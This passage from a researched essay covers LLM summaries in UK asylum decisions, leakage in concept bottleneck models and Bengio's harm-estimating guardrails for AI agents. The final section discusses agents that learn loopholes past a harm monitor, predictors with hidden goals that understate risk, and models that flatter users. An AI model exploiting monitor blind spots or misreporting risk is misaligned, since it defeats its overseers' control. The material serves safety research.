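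The instructions explain at least part of this. The prompt for a defence lawyer contained instructions to give arguments that helped the client, supporting facts and replies to likely counterarguments, while the prompt without a role contained only an instruction to summarise the judgment. A model that left out unhelpful facts was doing more or less what a lawyer would want.

The evidence is mixed on whether the selection favoured one side. In the automated check, the defence summaries included favourable facts only 1 to 4 percentage points more often than unfavourable ones, and the gap was slightly larger in the summaries written without an assigned role. Three people with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases and saw a much clearer slant. In the criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of those it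 wrote for prosecutors. Perhaps the readers responded to emphasis and tone, which a count of facts does not measure.

Cho and colleagues worry that models may come to infer a user's role from earlier conversations and adapt their summaries without being asked. Their experiment did not test this, but it does show that whoever writes the prompt has some control over what the reader learns, and a reader who has not seen the prompt can't easily correct for that influence.

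### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. Officials decide the claims, and no fixed rule determines the outcome from the summary. An official who doubts a summary can disregard it, whereas the rule in the eligibility example is applied to its inputs even if they are wrong.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. The groups with and without summaries had 60 and 15 officials in the first trial, and 45 and 15 in the second. Officials with summaries reported spending 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each interview transcript, which implies a reduction from about 72 minutes to 49.

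Specialists read every summary before the officials saw it. They removed 9% because of inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Of the officials who answered a survey, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in them. Only 26 people answered the survey, so the 23% that critics have since quoted as a share of caseworkers probably represents six people.

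Reviewers who checked a sample of the decisions found that quality was about the same with and without summaries. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly either, although the trial was too small to test other groups properly. None of the 11 officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people aren't always good judges of what has influenced them.

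The larger problem is that the trial compared officials who had screened summaries with officials who had none. Specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad, so the results are weak evidence of how officials handle bad ones. To test this, the Home Office could give some officials a complete summary of an interview and others a summary that lacks an important fact, let both groups use the transcript as usual, and compare their decisions.

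### The rollout

The Home Office extended the summaries to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. In July 2025, they had received a related tool that searches the department's information on applicants' home countries. Both tools use GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the result of a six-month investigation by the British campaign group Open Rights Group.

Specialists no longer read every summary. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that they checked 203 between April and July 2026. On first review, 22% failed. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the 203.

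Open Rights Group objects that 203 summaries amount to only about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases in those months. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the sample is still large enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points. But checking so few does almost nothing to protect the people in the other cases. If 15% of 70,000 summaries were unfit for use, officials received more than 10,000 unfit summaries.

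The new failure rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the specialists may have used a different standard. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's description of its marking form, released under freedom of information law. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting an overview of the case or scores 2 or less for consistency. The specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not make it fail. A fluent and consistent summary could therefore pass without the most important fact in the interview, unless a specialist decided that the omission made it useless.

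Officials can report faulty summaries by email, and according to Illingworth they sent seven reports in four months. Seven is very few if thousands of summaries were faulty. Officials may not have noticed the faults, which would be worrying, or they may have noticed them, relied on the transcript and not bothered to write, which would be fairly reassuring. We can't tell which from the number of reports.

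The effect on the asylum system's speed is also unclear. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. Many other things affect these numbers, so they don't show that the summaries slowed decisions. And 23 minutes per transcript is unlikely to make much difference to a wait that depends on staffing and policy.

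### Can a summary influence a claim that it cannot decide?

The government has responded to critics by saying that the tool has no power over outcomes. In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament in April, the minister then responsible said that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding. Regular quality checks assess whether officials have considered every document. In October a spokesperson repeated that the tools "do not make decisions on claims" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026).

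If officials always follow this instruction, an omission should do limited harm, because they will find the missing fact in the transcript. Illingworth doubts that they do. The 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so on this argument the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead.

The time saved does not necessarily mean that officials stopped reading the full transcript. They may need it more than once, first to understand the claim and again to write the decision, and the summary could shorten only the second reading. Some officials in the pilot described it as a refresher. People also read faster when they know what a document is about. Still, a saving of almost a third is large for a task that officials are supposed to perform in full, and the pilot did not record which parts of the transcript they read.

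Reading all the evidence does not remove the summary's influence either. Suppose a man says early in his interview that he left home because he could not find work, and two hours later that the police had twice come looking for him. If the summary mentions only the work, the official starts the transcript thinking the man is an economic migrant, and may treat the police visits as an afterthought. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, argue more generally that a signature at the end does not undo the effect of a text that shaped what the official saw. They add that caseworkers have no duty to check the tools' output against the source. The absence of that duty is compatible with the minister's answer, since an official can read all the evidence without comparing it with the summary.

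In March 2026 Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) set out three barristers' legal case against the tools. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the barristers argue that the Home Office may be breaching its duties on procedural fairness, data protection and equality, and that applicants could challenge decisions on these grounds. One of their concerns is that people can't correct inaccurate summaries of their own personal data. Applicants could make this argument without proving that the summary determined the outcome, which some German courts require in cases about credit scores. The opinion is not a court ruling, and Open Rights Group, which commissioned it, campaigns against the tools.

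### Source links and other checks

The pilot's summaries had no references to show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left them out to keep the tool simple, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. The policy search tool does give references, and officials have to open the full document before they rely on it. Users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries.

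Links would help an official catch a false statement. If the summary gives the date of an arrest, the official can click on it and read the claimant's own words. But links are attached only to statements in the summary, so they can't lead anyone to a fact that it leaves out. An official who followed every link and found no errors might even become too confident that the summary was complete.

To find omissions, a reviewer has to go through the transcript and check which parts are missing from the summary. Cho and colleagues suggest checking for omissions before anyone passes a summary on, and displays that let users compare what different summaries leave out, but they tested neither. A simple tool would highlight every passage of the transcript that has no counterpart in the summary. When 50 pages are reduced to one or two, it would highlight nearly everything, so someone would still have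 to judge which omissions matter. A second model could narrow down the highlighted passages, but it might overlook the same facts as the model that wrote the summary.

The claimant is the person most likely to notice an important omission. Illingworth points out that asylum seekers are allowed to correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary, and that the Home Office does not tell them it used AI. Showing them the summary would take time and require translation, and some would no doubt dispute wording that makes no difference. But a page or two is much quicker to check than a 50-page transcript, and a lawyer could often do it. The department could try this with a few hundred claimants and count how often they find an omission that an official agrees is important.

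For now, the Home Office checks these summaries internally. Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit, but it has no plans to do so. Bot Mutiny reports that the official inspector of borders and immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but would not confirm which topics are under consideration. The inspector had already found in 2025 that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "were varied".

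## Neural networks that must decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has to base its decision on the answers to a list of questions that people set in advance, whereas a language model that summarises a file selects which facts to mention. Concept bottleneck models are a type of neural network, a model with many internal numbers that a training program adjusts until the outputs match known examples. An ordinary neural network goes straight from an image to an answer, and it is hard to work out which features mattered. With a concept bottleneck model, people can see the answers to the intermediate questions and change them. Researchers usually know the right answer for every test image, so they can examine how well the bottleneck confines the model much more precisely than anyone can with loans or asylum claims.

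The idea is older, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it its current name and form:

x → c → y

Here x is the input (such as an X-ray), c is the list of concepts, and y is the decision. The first stage turns x into a score for each concept. A simpler second stage computes y from these scores alone.

Suppose the first stage examines an X-ray of a knee and gives a score of 0.9 for a narrowed joint space, 0.8 for a bone spur and 0.1 for calcification. The second stage rates the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3:

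2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.65

The total rounds to 3. A radiologist notices that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and changes the spur score to 0. The total falls to 1.85, which rounds to 2. She only needs to know what a bone spur looks like, not how the network works. But the weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 usually come from training, so people choose the concepts but not how much each one counts.

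Koh and colleagues tested such models on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. In one experiment, they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background and swapped the backgrounds after training. Robins, for example, might always appear against the sky during training but not in the test. An ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds in the test, while the concept models misidentified 48% to 50%. Having to use the concepts made the models less dependent on the background.

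### Training the stages together or separately

A developer can train the two stages separately, with the second learning from the true concepts that people recorded for each image. Another option is to train the first stage, leave it fixed, and then train the second on its scores. The developer can also train both at once with a program that tries to minimise

error in the decision + λ × error in the concepts

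where the number λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues compared all three:

| Training method | Typical error in knee severity (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| One after the other | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Joint training did better on birds because the program could adjust the concept scores to improve the decision, but this can make the scores harder to correct. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee scores with the radiologists' values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But a jointly trained model with a λ of only 0.01 became slightly less accurate when they corrected its scores. The separately trained model was the most accurate when all ten scores were corrected.

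The corrections on birds are less convincing because correcting a bird's concepts partly gives away its species. The concept labels in the original data were unreliable, so the researchers used a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. As *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out, all birds of a species therefore have identical concepts, whereas each knee has its own.

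### How a score carries more than its concept

Suppose two X-rays get scores of 0.61 and 0.69 for a bone spur, and a radiologist would read both as "present". The second may come from a specialist hospital whose newer machine takes sharper images, which produce slightly higher scores. If that hospital's patients also tend to have severe arthritis, the second stage can learn to add severity whenever the spur score exceeds 0.65. The score then carries information about the hospital as well as the spur, which is called leakage.

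The radiologist can't see this, and her changes may do harm. If she confirms the first patient's spur by changing 0.61 to 1, the score passes 0.65 and the predicted severity rises, even though the model's score already indicated a spur.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage persists even when the first stage is trained without information about the decision. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a first stage to score whether each remaining image was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The true answer was always no. They then trained a second stage to tell from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The true answers are useless for this, so the second stage should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

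This happens because a score depends on how far an image is from the border between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so their scores differ even though both are correctly below the cut-off. The second stage learned to use those differences, which it could not have done if it had been trained only on the true yes-or-no answers, as in fully separate training.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the decision that graded scores add to yes-or-no answers:

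leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the decision y, c is the set of yes-or-no answers, and ĉ is the set of graded scores. In the digit experiment, the yes-or-no answers leave odd and even equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the graded scores let the second stage assign a 69% probability to one of them every time, the uncertainty would fall to 0.89 bits, and the leakage would be 0.11 bits.

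### Do yes-or-no concepts solve the problem?

One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage receives it, so that 0.61 and 0.69 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. The model was highly accurate with graded scores, which only leakage can explain, but its accuracy dropped to about 50% when the scores were rounded. Rounding also hides how certain the model was about each concept, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

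Many yes-or-no answers together can still carry a lot of information. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and treated the side of each boundary an image fell on as a concept. These concepts mean nothing to a person. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time among images of 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of meaningless concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no answers | Accuracy with graded scores |
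|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 2 | 65% | 72% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 different patterns, which is enough to group similar images together even if no single answer means anything.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites Mahinpei and colleagues for the view that yes-or-no concepts leak too, though less. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) holds that they can't leak if the developer trains the stages separately. The dispute is partly about definitions. Parisini and colleagues count only what a predicted concept reveals beyond its true value, and in the table the true values are themselves revealing. The broader definition seems more useful for human control,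 because it also covers accurate inputs that reveal something else, such as the credit-card criterion in SCHUFA's new score.

### Models that look equally good until someone corrects them

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage separately for each concept:

leakage = (what the predicted concept reveals about y − what the true concept reveals about y) / total uncertainty about y

If the result is negative, they count it as zero. A similar measure covers what the concepts reveal about one another.

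To test these measures, they built pairs of models with almost identical accuracy but different amounts of leakage. They then replaced every concept score with its true value and compared each model with a second stage trained on the true concepts from the start. The last two columns show how far the corrected models fell short.

| Artificial dataset | Accuracy of both models before correction | Shortfall, less leakage | Shortfall, more leakage |
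|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (numbers) | 99% | 0 points | 30 points |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 97% | 0 points | 14 points |
| 3dshapes (solid objects) | 100% | 0 points | 67 points |

Both models in the last pair already got nearly every concept right. The "corrections" only replaced scores such as 0.8 with exactly 1, but this ruined one of the models. Checking the accuracy of the concepts and the decisions would have given no reason to prefer either model.

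Across eight datasets, including bird photographs and images of skin lesions, the correlation between leakage about the decision and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest for skin lesions, the only medical dataset.

Leakage tends to increase when important concepts are missing from the list. Parisini and colleagues removed a sizeable share of the concepts and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the list omits this, the model may encode information about the spread in its score for grade. A doctor who corrects that score then also changes the information about the spread.

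Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when the second stage was too simple for the task. This is a problem for designers who choose a simple formula so that people can understand it, because joint training may move the complexity that the formula leaves out into the concept scores, where it is harder to see.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that people have control either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the measures to four types of model. Three had leakage scores of 0.05 to 0.11. The fourth scored 0.0017, but it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts contained no hidden information because the decision did not depend on them.

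### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to how developers train these models. Training penalises a score that fails to indicate its concept, but not one that also carries other information, so in principle a score could encode the entire image without penalty.

They added a penalty for any information a score carries beyond its concept. The table compares ordinary concept models with the strictest version of their model. Some features are not on the concept list. "Leakage" here is the share of the uncertainty about those features that the scores remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal.

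| Dataset and task | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, shape of an object | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D, shape of an object | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10, everyday images | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB, bird species | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2, animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

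The first row supports the claim in the title. The named concepts describe so little of an object's shape that the strict model was right only a quarter of the time. The ordinary model's nearly perfect accuracy was therefore a warning sign, because most of its success must have come from information that the concept names don't mention.

The results in the last three rows, which use photographs, are less dramatic. The strict model was 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate, and on CIFAR-10 it removed hardly any of the leakage. Correcting many concepts at once could make the ordinary models worse, but on the animal photographs, where there was little leakage, all the models responded to corrections in nearly the same way. The strength of the bottleneck seems to depend on how well the named concepts cover the task.

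### The defence of leakage

In practice, lists of concepts are almost never complete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee everything that will matter. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate and people won't use it.

The paper compares two models that had only 22 bird concepts to work with. The first relied on those concepts alone and identified 47.6% of the birds. The second also had 500 unnamed channels that could carry information from the image to its second stage, and it identified 73.3%. The two models' concept scores were about equally accurate.

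Adding unnamed channels had made earlier models hard to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga addressed this by adding a penalty during training. The program replaced all the concept scores with their true values and penalised any wrong decisions that followed, so the second stage had to learn to use the concepts properly. The resulting model improved when it received corrections, and it weighted the concepts much as the restricted model did. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about as many as two restricted models with different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

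Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed part of the model contains what the named concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes.

This argument is good when the aim is to name a bird correctly, but weaker when a decision needs reasons. The restricted model is less accurate, but anyone who knows its concept scores knows everything its second stage used. With 500 unnamed channels, a loan applicant could have every named concept in her favour and still be refused for a reason that nobody at the bank can state. European law requires lenders to explain the principles they applied, and the bank could not do so. Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same problem, that a task is unsuitable for this kind of model if the concepts are insufficient and no more are available.

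### Corrections that stop halfway

Espinosa Zarlenga's training method covers the case in which someone corrects every concept. Few people would check 50 or 100 concepts for each decision, and fixing only some of them can do harm. Suppose the first stage tends to miss bone spurs in images from an old machine, and an unnamed channel has learned to add a point of severity for that machine to compensate. For a knee with a true severity of 2:

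Before correction: 1 (narrowing) + 0 (missed spur) + 1 (old machine) = 2

After correction: 1 (narrowing) + 1 (spur) + 1 (old machine) = 3

The radiologist was right about the spur, but her correction made the decision wrong because two errors had cancelled out.

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, measured how common such harm is (*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*). They trained models to classify birds using 80 different lists of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, the models had slightly less error once every concept was correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than before the first correction.

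They then added a second penalty, which applies during training whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and the average size of the worst harm by 93%. Accuracy barely changed (78.1% compared with 78.2%). Harm was more common when the list of concepts left out more of what mattered.

The 91.2% figure includes any increase in average error, however small, and the worst increases averaged only 0.0054 on the researchers' scale. But the average could hide larger harm to individual cases, and Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions for benign leakage can't rule this out. They construct examples in which the conditions hold arbitrarily closely, yet a correct change to a concept does arbitrarily large harm.

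In another recent system, raising the scores of concepts known to be present fixed some answers and spoiled others. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this increased accuracy on birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. It fixed 61% of the wrong answers but made 10% of the right ones wrong, or about 14 mistakes fixed and 8 correct answers spoiled in every 100 photographs.

### Corrections made by people

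In all of these experiments, a program that had the right values made the corrections, whereas people must first notice that a concept is wrong. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, with help from a concept model that was correct on 70% of the images. Seven clinicians made a total of 93 changes to the concepts, 14 of which altered the model's suggested diagnosis. In a second study, 104 mostly non-expert players got advice from a model on the card game blackjack, and 23 of the 52 who could change its concepts did so. The concepts helped people understand the models, but accuracy did not increase significantly, and people sometimes trusted a model more than they should have.

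*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger studies with 705 participants in total. In the first, people judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw only the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, such as "time pressure". Letting people change the concepts did not raise accuracy further.

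Seeing the concepts helped most when the model was wrong. People who saw them were then right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. Much of the value may lie in giving people a reason to doubt an answer, which they can overrule without correcting the concepts. In the second study, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that the models help only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively use the model.

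### What carries over to a written rule

When people write the second stage, it can't learn that a spur score of 0.69 means a specialist hospital. If the rule only checks whether the score is above 0.5, the patients with 0.61 and 0.69 get the same result, and confirming a spur doesn't change it. This prevents the kind of leakage that researchers have studied most. That leakage can return if analysts tune the rule's weights and cut-offs to match past outcomes, because they are then training the second stage by hand and might well choose a cut-off of 0.65, which would separate the two patients.

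A fixed rule doesn't guarantee that the inputs mean what their names say. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes a self-driving car with a written rule to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If developers train the first stage only on whether the car should have stopped, it can label pedestrians as red lights and still pass every test, since both lead to a stop. If they then reuse it in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into someone. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses a similar example, in which the vehicle can proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

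Researchers call such errors reasoning shortcuts, and *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) notes that they become apparent only when a later task reuses the concepts. This matters because people are supposed to be able to change a written rule. Inputs that worked under the old rule may fail under the new one, so an organisation that amends its rule should check them against the facts they describe, even if every past decision was correct.

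Past decisions can also enter through the labels. Suppose a bank has 100 freelance and 100 salaried applicants, and 80 in each group have a reliable income. Its loan officers distrusted freelancers and approved only 40 of them, along with 80 of the salaried applicants. They ticked "reliable income" only for the applicants they approved. The bank trains a model to predict the tick and writes a rule that approves anyone the model marks as having a reliable income. Even if the model predicts every tick correctly, the rule repeats the officers' decisions, approving 40 freelancers and 80 salaried applicants, although it doesn't refer to freelancing.

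The problem is the target variable, as it was with the hospital score that predicted cost, and the usual checks don't detect it. The model's predictions match every label, and leakage is zero on Parisini and colleagues' measure because the predicted concept carries no more information than the recorded one. Training the stages separately doesn't help either, because the labels already reflect the officers' decisions.

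Correcting the concept by hand would expose the problem if the person doing it works from payslips and bank statements and doesn't know what the officers decided. Among 20 freelancers with a reliable income, such a reviewer would find about ten whom the model had marked as not having one. The bank could then relabel its old files in the same way and retrain the model. The experiments with formulas showed that people are generally good at this kind of coding, but someone has to pay them to go through the files.

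## Using a model's estimate of harm to stop an AI system

Most of the rules discussed so far decide what happens to people. Some AI researchers want to apply the same arrangement to AI systems. An agent, which is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by itself, proposes an action. A second model estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and a fixed rule blocks the action if the estimate is above a cut-off.

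The most developed version of this idea comes from the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, many of them at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. If the second model estimates a 0.3% risk of a serious outage and the cut-off is 0.1%, the rule blocks the patch, however useful it might be.

### How to bound an unknown risk

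Nobody knows the true risk of such an action, because different theories of how the world works can fit the same data and imply different risks. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a number that is probably at least as high as the true risk.

They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority. Following the most worried member is safe, but then a single member with an implausible theory could block everything. They propose following the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

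Each theory starts with a weight, called its prior probability, and the data change the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the data under the theory

Suppose that three theories about the patch remain:

| Theory | Weight after the data | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The patch is almost always harmless | 70% | 0.1% |
| It conflicts with some older software | 25% | 1% |
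| It disables a shared safety check | 5% | 20% |

A rule with a 5% cut-off would allow the patch if it used the weighted average risk of 1.3%, but would block it if it used the 20% risk under the most worrying theory.

Bengio and colleagues rank theories by weight to decide which are plausible. They keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.04, the third theory stays, because its 5% weight is more than 4% of the total. With α at 0.1, it drops out and the highest remaining risk is 1%, so the patch goes ahead.

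The proof depends on keeping the true theory in this set. Since the true theory generates the data, the data are unlikely to count heavily against it for long. The probability that its weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting weight is at most δ. For example, there is at most a 5% chance that it ever falls below a twentieth of where it started. If the designers choose

α < δ × starting weight of the true theory

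then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight always stays above α. The combined weight in the comparison can't exceed 1, so the true theory always qualifies. The highest risk in the set is then at least the true one:

true risk ≤ highest risk among the plausible theories

This holds at every step, even if the agent's earlier actions influence the data it sees. When the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, a simpler rule also works after enough observations. It uses the theory with the largest product of weight and risk, which is again the third in the table. The proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

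The result assumes that the true theory is on the list with a starting weight above zero, and that someone can calculate the weights. Neither assumption is easy to meet when the theories describe something as complicated as the internet. To choose α, designers also need a lower limit on the true theory's starting weight, even though they don't know which theory is true.

### A slot machine that explodes

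Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determines which features increase the reward. Each of the 1,024 possible patterns is a theory with the same starting weight. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a set level, so the levers with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls.

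For comparison, one version of the rule knew the hidden pattern and therefore the exact risk of every lever. With a small cut-off it hardly ever let the machine explode, but with a cut-off of 10% it often did. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion in 25 pulls is

1 − 0.9²⁵ = 93%

So even perfect estimates did not protect against a badly chosen cut-off.

The results for the cautious rule depended heavily on α. To be 95% sure of keeping the true pattern among the plausible ones, α must be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the rule rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned very little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a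 rule that used the average risk.

In the experiment, the rule overestimated risk at least as often as the mathematics requires. But the settings with a strong guarantee were close to useless in this game. The experiment also used only 1,024 theories, which a computer can check one by one, and that is impossible for realistic problems. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution and the difficulty of the calculation among the problems still to solve.

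### A small error over a million actions

A company may run an agent for far more than 25 steps. If each action independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful outcome in a million actions is 1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000.

| True risk per action | Chance of harm in a million actions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 63% |
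| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.99% |

Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance of harm over a million actions, and so sets the cut-off at 1 in 100 million per action. If the model estimates that risk for actions whose true risk is 1 in a million, its error is less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, but the chance of harm over the million actions rises from 1% to 63%.

Most actions would presumably be much safer than the cut-off requires, which makes the table too pessimistic. But an agent that searches for profitable actions that pass the rule will tend to find those whose risk the model underestimates. Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning such loopholes. Learning them would have much the same effect as when the loan officers repeatedly tried to get a customer past the cut-off.

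People also can't easily check estimates of such small risks. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 100 million, they would have to observe about 300 million similar actions without any harm. For serious harms, the estimate therefore has to rest on an argument about how the model works.

### Scientist AI

The 2024 bound assumes that the model reports what it has inferred. A model with goals of its own might give a low estimate of harm for an action that served them. In 2025 Bengio and co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to have no such goals. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act and the pursuit of goals. The designers want to keep the intelligence and limit the other two.

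In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a formal argument for the part of the system that makes the predictions. Its training data would distinguish facts from claims. If a supplier writes that its software is safe, the data would record that the supplier wrote this, and the model would have to estimate separately whether the software is safe. The model is meant to explain what people write, including the goals and deceptions behind it, rather than imitate it.

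Training would also reward the model only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Developers often train current language models by rewarding answers that a grader approves of. Bengio and colleagues argue that this pushes models towards answers that influence people instead of simply informing them. They point to models that flatter users, sometimes by endorsing dangerous beliefs or plans. A harm model trained this way might learn to give the estimates its graders like.

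The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that lets too much harm past the rule:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group untrained, randomly initialised predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

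The theorem follows easily from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either in practice. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can do severe harm to 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

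Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the argument needs something close to independence, because one misconception, such as treating a certain kind of flattery as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. R might then be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues propose searching many trained predictors for dangerous ones. This search would refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim by finding none.

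LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* therefore recommends Scientist AI as one layer of protection alongside independent checks.

### What people still choose

As Bengio and colleagues state in the 2026 paper, people have to define the harm. One of their examples is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor "beyond a specified threshold". A government and a large technology company might well disagree about where to set that threshold.

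Designers could write the definition of harm in ordinary language and let the model assign probabilities to different readings of it. This is meant to make the rule cautious, but it also gives the model some control over what the rule means. Suppose a message to a user has a 0.01% risk of causing physical injury and a 5% risk of causing serious distress, and the rule blocks any message with more than a 0.1% risk of "harm". If the model gives a 10% probability to the reading that includes distress, the average risk across readings is about 0.5% and the rule blocks the message. If it gives that reading 1%, the average is 0.06% and the rule allows the message.

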